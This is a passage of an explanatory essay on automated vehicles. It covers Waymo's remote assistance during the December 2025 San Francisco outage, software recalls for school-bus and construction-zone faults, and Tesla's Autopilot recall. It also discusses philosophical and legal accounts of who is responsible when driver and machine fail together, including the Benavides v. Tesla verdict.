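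If the company has only 20 workers on duty, they can handle 40 requests a minute. Each car drives for five minutes between requests, so 200 moving cars are enough to produce that many. If cars wait in the road for answers, the fleet therefore settles at about 200 cars driving and 800 standing still, and each request takes about 20 minutes. This happens even though the company has more than twice the staff it needs on a normal day and every car behaves as its designers intended.

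Few real figures are available. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers answering without a break could handle 2.8 requests per car per hour. This is a poor guide to how often Waymo's cars actually send requests, because the company hasn't published the average length of a request and some of the cars are always off the road.

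None of the seven operators would tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo said the figure would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also said the raw number of requests wasn't a useful measure of how well its cars drive, because they resolve most requests alone. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the number of times a car stood still until a worker answered, which would show how much the fleet depends on its staff.

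Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The company didn't give the total number of interactions, so these shares show that the cars now request help with different things, but not how much less often they request it.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it also said that some cars sent workers requests to confirm that they could proceed, and that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog.

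Waymo's representative refused to tell a state hearing on 9 January how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed the stoppage data in its filing.

According to the filing, some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and workers took longer to answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

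Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March. The county's transportation authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage (SFCTA, 2026). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which agrees with the remaining 4 per cent in Waymo's filing. The authority also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Wang (2026)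 reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that video at the hearing showed fire engines and city buses stuck behind the taxis.

As in the invented example, one fault in the outage caused many cars to request help at once. Nobody outside the company can say how closely the numbers match, because Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests came in, how long each took to answer or how many workers were on duty. At the March hearing, it also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

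Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, since Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going out and the surge in requests. But Waymo had also designed the cars to ask for confirmation, a precaution it says dates from its early deployment. Waiting at a junction was cautious for one car but became a hazard when many did it at once. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle outages.

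Two other problems may have slowed recovery. The outage affected mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't send a request for help. In its own accounts, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so that someone might have to free particular cars first. A worker who deals with cars one at a time, in queue order, can't easily tell which ones those are.

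### What the law asks of remote workers

California adopted new rules for automated cars in April 2026. The *Order to Adopt* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines a remote assistant as a person who can give a car information or advice, revise its goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to come to a safe stop. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department adjusted its definitions of a remote assistant and a remote driver to match SAE's after companies complained about the earlier wording.

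A company must submit a safety case before it can run cars without a driver. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that its system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The company must describe what triggers a request for help, how fast workers respond and what they can see. It must also give the average and maximum signal delay and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. This covers some of what the operators declined to tell Markey, although figures reported to a regulator aren't necessarily public.

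The rules, some of which take effect in stages, also set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote workers. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds, and must direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second limit would have helped San Francisco's emergency services, who in one case waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond. It doesn't apply to requests for help from the cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of its taxis waited for remote workers.

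Germany gives the remote human a more definite role. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required every driverless car in public traffic to have a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*), who must be a natural person. The supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving at any time, which makes the car bring itself to a safe stop. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, and could, for example, let the car cross a solid line to pass the parked delivery van.

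The supervisor must also act on the car's reports about its technical condition, and contact the passengers immediately when the car has put itself into a safe stop. Under German law, the car must always follow the supervisor's instruction to stop, but it must check any instruction to move and reject a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

The remote supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. Most of the supervisor's duties begin when the car sends a signal, so the right to stop the car at any time is of little use against a danger it hasn't reported.

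### Whether answering requests counts as supervision

Nyholm defines a supervised agent as one that acts while watched by an authority who can stop it or take control. By Waymo's account of its workers, its cars don't meet the first part of this definition. Waymo rejected Markey's comparison of these workers to the dispatchers who follow aircraft throughout a flight, saying that its workers don't continuously monitor any vehicle. Tesla's workers can't even connect to a car at will, because software assigns them to one that needs help.

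The definition of supervision fits better during the seconds that a request lasts. The worker can then see the scene, approve or change the plan and, at Motional, direct the car to stop safely, but she can't make the car follow a path it rejects.

Nyholm could reply that supervision doesn't require constant watching. A senior doctor on call at home supervises the junior doctor on the ward, even though she hears only about the patients he calls about. The comparison is fair, but that arrangement depends on the junior having trained for years to recognise when a case is beyond him, and on the senior doctor being able to visit the ward or read the notes without waiting for a call. If he is confidently wrong and doesn't call, she can't help that patient.

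A driverless taxi requests help from a remote worker if it can't interpret a set of cones. But if it misreads a cyclist's hand signal as a wave and pulls out, it sends no request, so no worker is watching. Remote assistance deals only with problems the car detects. In a Level 2 car, the driver must catch the failures the car doesn't detect, but in a driverless taxi nobody is assigned to do this.

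Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is the right test of safety, but a fleet could pass it with workers who supervise very little, provided the cars rarely made confident mistakes. Passing the test would not make those workers supervisors in Nyholm's sense.

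The company that operates the taxis better fits the title of supervisor. It can monitor the whole fleet and stop it, as Waymo did at 5:55 pm on the day of the outage. But this supervision works over minutes or hours, and Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. The company can keep taxis out of a blacked-out district, but only a taxi's own software can react in time to avoid hitting a cyclist.

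## Software updates as a form of control

A few weeks after a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, the company that runs it can update the software to change how all its taxis behave around cyclists, though it couldn't have stepped in fast enough to prevent the collision. Carmakers have the same power over many of the cars they have sold. They can send new driving software to an owner's car overnight, and in the morning it may brake, merge and overtake differently.

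When nobody on board supervises the car, Nyholm counts the engineers who update its software as its supervisors. Whether a driverless taxi has a supervisor in his sense therefore depends largely on how well engineers can control it through updates.

### From an incident to a new release

Developers' methods differ, but most corrections go through similar stages. Suppose the shopper is supervising her car when it passes too close to a cyclist beside a row of parked vans, and she has to steer away.

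Before an update can fix a problem, the maker has to find out about it. The car may send a recording when the driver overrides it, or the driver may complain. But some events never reach the maker. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an analysis of Tesla crashes, explains that Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18 per cent of crashes recorded by American police set off an airbag. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile connection can also block the data.

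If the report arrives, an engineer decides whether it shows a fault and how urgent the fault is. The team then searches the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. Somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and a search limited to parked vans in daylight could leave the car no better at passing cyclists at night.

Next, the engineers change the software. They might add a rule that the car must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres. A rule is easy to inspect but can clash with others, such as the one against crossing a solid line. Or they can retrain the driving model with more examples of cyclists and vans. Retraining adjusts many internal numbers at once, so it may also change how the car behaves in scenes the engineers didn't mean to affect. Engineers call it a regression when a new version does worse than the old one at something.

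The team tests the new version in simulation, on the original incident and on many other scenes. People choose the scenes and decide what result is good enough. A regression goes undetected if none of the scenes triggers it.

A manager then approves a staged release, in which a small part of the fleet gets the software first. This limits the damage from an obvious fault but can miss a rare one. Suppose a regression causes an average of one dangerous event per 100,000 km, and the first group of cars covers 100,000 km in its trial week. The chance that the week passes without an event is still about 37 per cent. The maker therefore has to keep monitoring after the whole fleet has the new version, and may have to repeat the process if it finds a problem.

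### A fault that arrived in an update

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's taxis stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove on too early. Waymo gives its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report safety defects to the regulator.

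The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off. The older feature had not caused this problem before the release.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
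| 20 August | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, identify the cause and write a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send the correction out ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the fleet in stages |
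| 2 December | A more senior safety board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The first car got the correction 44 days after the first known event, and the last cars after 56 days. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but nobody had to bring one in because Waymo had updated them all before it decided to call the correction a recall.

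The correction stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Even so, Waymo's cars had committed at least four more violations in Austin, Texas, by late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said its performance had improved materially and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

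One of these violations involved the remote worker's error that Senator Markey's office had raised. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a worker in Michigan, who replied "No". It then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

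The software stopped the car correctly, but the car and the remote worker together still made the mistake of passing the bus. An engineer looking only at the fault from September might count the stop as a success, even though fixing one part of a joint system doesn't necessarily fix the whole.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The later incidents show that the cars could still pass school buses illegally after the update, whether because of the original fault or for other reasons. However, the period after the update was much longer than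 the period before, so the count doesn't show that the update was useless.

### Two attempts at construction zones

Waymo's next large correction was similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April 2026 when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

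On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second explanation would mean that, as with the school buses, a sensible goal outweighed a more important one.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 16 June it began sending out software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could run without a driver had the update. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

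In June, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company had three times kept its cars running after a quick fix, only to have more incidents. The other two cases involved school buses and flooded roads. He asked why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work.

His doubts look stronger after three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective. The June update may have prevented other incursions, but not enough to satisfy the regulator.

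### An update aimed at the driver

Tesla's December 2023 recall covered every model with Autopilot, its Level 2 system. The defect was in how the car kept the driver involved in supervising it, so the update changed how the car treated the driver.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes initially alleged to involve Autopilot, though it later excluded many as unrelated, unclear or another driver's fault. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, yet many braked in the last second or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely.

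The letter NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in Tesla's update:

- an optional setting that makes it more obvious when the driver has switched off the automatic steering by accident
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly had to cut off
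- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen, in two models

The first change addressed a confusing design in which turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA reviewed 446 crashes in detail and found 55 that seemed to fit this pattern. With the new setting, turning the wheel cancels both functions and the car slows down noticeably.

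But in cars already on the road, the setting was off unless the driver found it in a menu and switched it on. Drivers could also switch it off again, even while the car was moving. Those who didn't know the old design was confusing had little reason to look for the setting.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, according to its *EA22002 Close Resume*. By 6 May it had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including nine frontal collisions and five that followed accidental steering overrides. Its test centre found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new versions with the cabin camera covered. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it.

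Twenty crashes in updated cars show that the update didn't eliminate the problem. Whether it reduced the problem depends on how far those cars had travelled, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. These early findings establish that a correction can be sent to every car without changing how every driver supervises.

### The supervisor who learned the old version

A driver who has used a system for months knows roughly where it fails, but an update can make this knowledge out of date. The shopper, for example, may have learned that her car misjudges one roundabout and brakes late for buses, so she covers the brake in those situations.

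Suppose the old version of the software makes 10 dangerous mistakes per 10,000 km and the driver catches 90 per cent of them, so she misses one. The new version makes only 5 over the same distance, but she catches 75 per cent, so she misses 1.25 on average. The engineers would count half as many mistakes, but the number she misses has risen by a quarter. She would have to catch 80 per cent of the new version's mistakes to be as safe as before.

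She may catch fewer because rarer mistakes make her complacent, but the same figures can arise even if she stays just as attentive. Suppose she always catches 95 per cent of the mistakes she has learned to expect and 70 per cent of the others.

| Mistakes per 10,000 km | Old version | Caught | New version | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 7.6 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.8 |
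| Total | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3.75 |

The update removed seven mistakes that the driver nearly always caught and added two that she often misses. If it had only removed the seven, just 0.65 mistakes would have got past her. So an update that only removes mistakes makes a driver safer if she stays as attentive as before, and the danger comes from new mistakes or from her paying less attention.

After some weeks, the driver may learn where the new version fails. If she gets back to catching 90 per cent of the car's mistakes, only half a mistake per 10,000 km gets past her, and the update has become a clear improvement. But if a new release arrives every month, she may never catch up. A maker that tests new software only in simulation will miss these effects, because it measures the car's mistakes but not how the driver responds to them.

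### Who can refuse

A robotaxi passenger has no say in software updates. Waymo explains in its recall reports that it doesn't need to notify owners because it owns all the affected cars. A passenger may not know that the software has changed, and if she dislikes the new version, her only option is to travel some other way.

The people most at risk may have even less influence. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars at the times when children were getting on and off buses. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused the request, according to CBS News. The district could report violations but had no authority over the cars, whereas California's regulator could take them off the freeways.

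A private owner has more choice. American law requires manufacturers to tell owners about a safety recall and repair the car free of charge, but an owner can ignore the notice. A car may not install even a software repair as soon as it arrives. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the date it sent the update to each car and the date the car installed it.

An owner could have a good reason to delay an update. In the invented example, she is safer at first with the old version because she knows its faults. But a pedestrian who might be hit by her car has no say in the decision, and a permanent right to drive with a known dangerous fault is hard to defend. It is more reasonable to let the owner decide how briskly the car pulls away from an empty junction.

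Nyholm's examples differ in a similar way. He describes engineers updating a car to fit their own judgement of how it should drive, but updating a military robot to follow the commanding officers' preferences more closely. An update to the shopper's car may do both at once, for example by correcting a braking fault and replacing the driving style she had chosen. If the maker bundles these changes, she can't accept the braking fix without the new driving style.

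### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 156 has governed software updates to vehicles since 2021 in countries that adopt it. The European Union and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing updates, including a way to identify which cars an update is for and check that it is compatible with them. If an update would affect anything covered by the vehicle's approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authorities before releasing it.

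Before the car installs an update, the manufacturer must also be able to tell the user the update's purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long the installation will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether the installation succeeded and what changed. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

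These rules cover notice but don't give the owner a general right to refuse an update. The notice may also be too vague to help her supervise the car. For example, "Improved braking for stationary traffic" doesn't tell her that the car will now start braking at 35 metres instead of 50. She needs to know this because she may be using the old distance to judge whether the car has detected the queue.

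The separate UN regulation on automated driving systems covers cars that drive without a supervising driver. It was adopted in June 2026 but had not come into force as of late 2026. It requires manufacturers to maintain a safety management system, make a safety case, monitor their cars in service and report serious safety problems to the authorities. Such monitoring matters for updates because approval before release can't reveal every regression. It would also give authorities evidence of whether a correction had worked, which they would otherwise have to collect from citations and news reports.

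### The next trip and the present one

Even a perfect update corrects only the trips a car makes after receiving it. In the eight weeks between the first known school-bus event and the end of the November update, cars without the correction could repeat the fault at any stop. The engineers writing the correction could not keep a particular car stopped while children crossed.

A company can protect people faster, sometimes within a day, by restricting where its cars drive. Waymo did this in May, one day after seven cars had entered construction lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another temporary restriction, which Waymo applied to all affected cars because they might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop.

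The engineers therefore supervise a version of the software, which they can observe across thousands of trips and replace if it drives badly, even if nobody supervises the individual trips. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, the company said it would continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel, who can brake while the engineers work on the next version.

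## Who is responsible when human and machine fail together

Suppose the shopper's supervised car hits a cyclist on the way to the store. She looked up from the radio a second too late, and the maker had known about the fault for three weeks but hadn't finished testing the fix. Nyholm would look for the people who were collaborating with the car. The two candidates are the shopper, who chose the store and was supposed to be watching the road, and the maker, which decided how the car drives.

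### One car in two collaborations

In a short reply to Nyholm, the philosopher Roos de Jong accepts that a car like this one doesn't act alone. De Jong objects that the car takes part in two collaborations at once, and that the people in one aren't collaborating with the people in the other. The adult and the child in Nyholm's bank robbery formed one team with one leader, but the shopper and the programmers don't form a team. Neither takes orders from the other, and their interests may differ, for instance over how much to spend on testing.

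Nyholm offered five questions for finding the responsible humans, and admitted that ranking an owner and a company is hard. De Jong thinks he should have drawn a stronger conclusion. If one person can stop the car, another can update it and someone else is best placed to observe it, the questions identify several people but don't settle how responsible each of them is. On the grocery trip, the answers look like this:

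| Question | Supervised car | Car that may call her back | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is supervising it? | Shopper | Nobody continuously, though the shopper must respond to a takeover request | Nobody continuously, though the company oversees the fleet |
| Who can take over or stop it now? | Shopper, if she reacts in time | Shopper, after some delay | Company, though the shopper can usually ask it to pull over |
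| Whose driving style does it follow? | Mostly the maker's, with some choice for the shopper | Mostly the maker's | Company's |
| Who can best observe how it drives? | Shopper on this trip, maker across all its cars | Maker | Company |
| Who understands how it works? | Maker, and the shopper in outline | Maker, and the shopper in outline | Company |

The answers agree most about the taxi, where the company appears in every row, and least about the supervised car. There, the shopper is best placed to brake, but the maker understands the software and set most of the car's driving style. This is awkward for Nyholm, because his comparison with a parent and child fits the supervised car best.

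Many firms may also have helped build an automated car that carries a single company's name. De Jong points out that networks of firms with no clear hierarchy often develop these cars, so a taxi's sensors, maps and driving software may come from different suppliers. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm that none of them intended or directly caused.

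De Jong then borrows from Danaher's discussion of command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders answer for what their subordinates do. A law could make a carmaker's senior managers answer for every crash, and everyone would know the rule in advance. But if hardly anyone could have anticipated a particular crash, people might think it unfair to give the managers all the blame that a death seems to call for. If the law made exceptions for such crashes, the managers would get less blame, and nobody would get the rest. Spreading the blame over everyone involved avoids singling out one group, but de Jong thinks the shares must then add up to the right total, and somebody has to work out each one.

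Shares of blame may not have to add up to 100 per cent, as shares of a bill do. If two lifeguards are both asleep when a swimmer drowns, each may deserve as much blame as if he had been on duty alone.

Veluwenkamp (2022), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes two easily confused worries. One is that no appropriate person is responsible for a harm. The other is that somebody is responsible but we can't find out who. De Jong's examples mostly support the second. That worry is still serious, since the cyclist's family can't hold anyone to account if two suppliers blame each other and nobody can check who is right. Better records and clearer duties would help with this problem, but record-keeping can't help if no appropriate person is responsible.

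### Control without partnership

Some philosophers would prefer cars to be designed so that someone is already responsible before anything goes wrong. Their standard is meaningful human control, a term from the political and legal debate about autonomous weapons.

In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch national roads agency, Rijkswaterstaat, Santoni de Sio (2016) recommended introducing automated cars only in ways that preserve meaningful human control. He thought good design could achieve this in cars that a person on board can also drive, and in slow "pods" that a supervisor, possibly remote, monitors continuously. He thought fully automated cars might meet the standard in principle, but considered this problematic with the technology and law of the time. Today's driverless taxis go further than he recommended, because their remote workers answer requests rather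 than monitor each car throughout its trip.

Two years later, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control, which Veluwenkamp summarises:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system has the mental and physical capacities that their role requires, and is adequately aware of that role and of their own responsibility.

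Neither condition requires the car to have goals or to act together with anyone. Floodgates could meet both if they open when the river threatens the town and an engineer who understands them knows she is responsible for them. One can therefore defend the standard without deciding whether Nyholm or Köhler is right about collaboration.

"System" here includes the machine and the people and institutions around it, so the reasons it should track belong to many people. These reasons also vary in how close they are to the action. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the example of a car steering right on a motorway. The driver intends to take the exit, but she also intends to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these intentions explain the turn, but the intention to take the exit is nearer to it than the intention to do well at work. Near reasons are usually simpler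 and closer in time to the action.

As George and colleagues note, designers can make a car respond more to the driver's immediate reasons or more to the distant reasons of people further up the chain, such as regulators. The two can conflict, as when a driver in a hurry wants to break the speed limit. The tracking condition requires the car to respond to the relevant reasons, but by itself it doesn't rank them.

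### The standard in a supervised car

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. Here is how they might apply to the shopper's supervised car.

| Property | In the supervised car | How a design can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit range of morally significant situations in which the system may operate | The maker specifies where the car may drive itself, for example whether this includes streets around schools | The driver can switch the system on anywhere |
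| Compatible pictures of the situation | The driver and the car each represent what the other is doing well enough to fit in with it | She can't tell whether the car has detected the queue ahead |
| Responsibility in proportion to ability and authority | She answers only for what she has the power and the right to control | The law holds her responsible for a failure that leaves her no time to react |
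| Clear links between the car's actions and people who know they are responsible | Records show who chose the braking distance and who approved the last update | Nobody at the company regards the choice as theirs |

Putting a human in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee that she can fairly be held responsible when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp points out that a person who can stop a machine may lack the information to judge when to do so, and that it isn't appropriate to hold her responsible for the decision in that case.

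The requirement of proportion matters most to the shopper. If an ordinary driver can't react in time to a certain kind of failure, the maker must either give her more time or accept more responsibility. Nyholm's questions lead to a similar conclusion, but he designed them to identify who is responsible, and they don't set a minimum standard for cars.

Checking whether a car meets the standard is difficult. Earlier researchers relied on crash analyses or interviews with users. In the Delft experiment, George and colleagues tried a questionnaire with questions matched to the properties. For example, drivers' ratings of whether they had sufficient control were meant to reflect the match between responsibility and ability, and the rating for working together was meant to reflect compatible pictures of the situation. But the same experiment suggested that drivers' sense of control is a poor measure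 of their actual control, so high ratings can't establish that a car meets the standard.

### Whose reasons the car should follow

Veluwenkamp supports the standard but thinks its defenders have been unclear about what a "reason" is. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose the shopper wants to pass a parked van at 50 km/h because she is in a hurry and believes the road is clear, but a child is standing behind the van. Her hurry and her belief give her a motivating reason to keep going, but the child's presence is a normative reason to slow down.

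Other writers on meaningful human control had described tracking in terms of drivers' intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the tracking standard builds on theories that hold people responsible for an action only if they can respond to good reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason when she takes the drug, but she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. By the same logic, a car that carries out the shopper's wish to hurry past the van isn't under the right kind of control.

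It seems correct that an automated car should track good reasons rather than the driver's intentions, but somebody must then decide in advance which facts count as good reasons and how much weight each one gets. Engineers can estimate what a driver intends from her use of the wheel and pedals, but they can't measure what she ought to do. The car will sometimes overrule her, and the people who programmed it will have made that decision.

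Veluwenkamp also criticizes using tracking to find out who is responsible. Some defenders have argued that if a car responds fully to its driver's intentions, she is fully responsible for what it does. This works for intentions because each one belongs to a particular person, but a good reason may not. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. The child behind the van is then as much a reason for the engineer as for the shopper to want the car to slow down. If it does slow down, it is tracking both people's reasons, so we can't use tracking to tell which of them is in control.

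He sees three possible solutions and prefers the last. Defenders of the standard could reject those moral theories, which would put off the many people who hold them. They could go back to tracking intentions, but would need another justification for the standard. Or they could use tracking only to judge whether the car behaves as it should, and use tracing alone to decide who is responsible.

A defender might reply that people can share a reason and still have different jobs. The child gives everyone a reason to want the car to slow down, but the engineer's job is to make the car detect children, and the shopper's is to brake if it doesn't. This sensible reply distinguishes people by their roles and abilities, which the tracing condition examines, so it is close to Veluwenkamp's own solution.

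Tracing is also limited because it requires at least one responsible person but provides no way to divide responsibility among several. In the crash with the cyclist, the person in the driver's seat meets this requirement, and several people at the company probably do too.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

American juries have to quantify this division of responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He drove through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while bending to look for it (Insurance Journal, 2026). His car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

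In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent in August 2025, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The damages were as follows, based on Reuters (2025).

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| McGee's 67 per cent, which he does not have to pay under this verdict | about $86.4 million |
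| Tesla's 33 per cent | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | about $243 million |

McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled a separate case with the victims' side.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects, which Tesla (2025) listed in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. They said that Autopilot worked on a road for which Tesla hadn't designed it, that it checked the driver's attention only through his hands on the wheel, and that its automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane, while the Chevrolet was parked off the road. The first complaint closely resembles the requirement that a system have an explicit range of situations in which it may operate. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings.

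Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. The company argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that the plaintiffs' experts hadn't identified any car with all the features they said the Model S should have had.

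McGee's admission doesn't clear Tesla, because a crash can have more than one cause. It's quite possible both that he would have avoided the crash by watching the road and that Tesla would have prevented it by disabling Autopilot there. Tesla's stronger point is that a man willing to hunt for his phone with his foot on the accelerator might have done the same in a car without Autopilot. The plaintiffs answer that he took the risk partly because he had been given the wrong idea of what the system could do. According to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, they told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude this.

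Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July a coalition of business groups urged the court to reject what they regard as a new duty to install non-standard features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026). On 9 November, Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) that Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness and asking the court to throw out the verdict. The appeal was still undecided at that point.

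The judges could also uphold the finding of fault but reduce the damages. Tesla told the trial court that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owes, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution caps them at the compensatory amount.

How much a company pays for a given share of fault depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing. Tesla would owe that driver no compensation, even if its conduct were as bad as in a crash that hurt someone else.

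The jurors considered what McGee and Tesla had each done wrong, much as Köhler would ask about the handler and the trainer of a police dog. They didn't have to decide whether the Model S was an agent or whether it was collaborating with McGee.

### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Britain's Parliament has tried to allocate responsibility before crashes happen. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. The shopper's car needs supervision, so it can't qualify, and she would be liable for its driving as she would in any other car.

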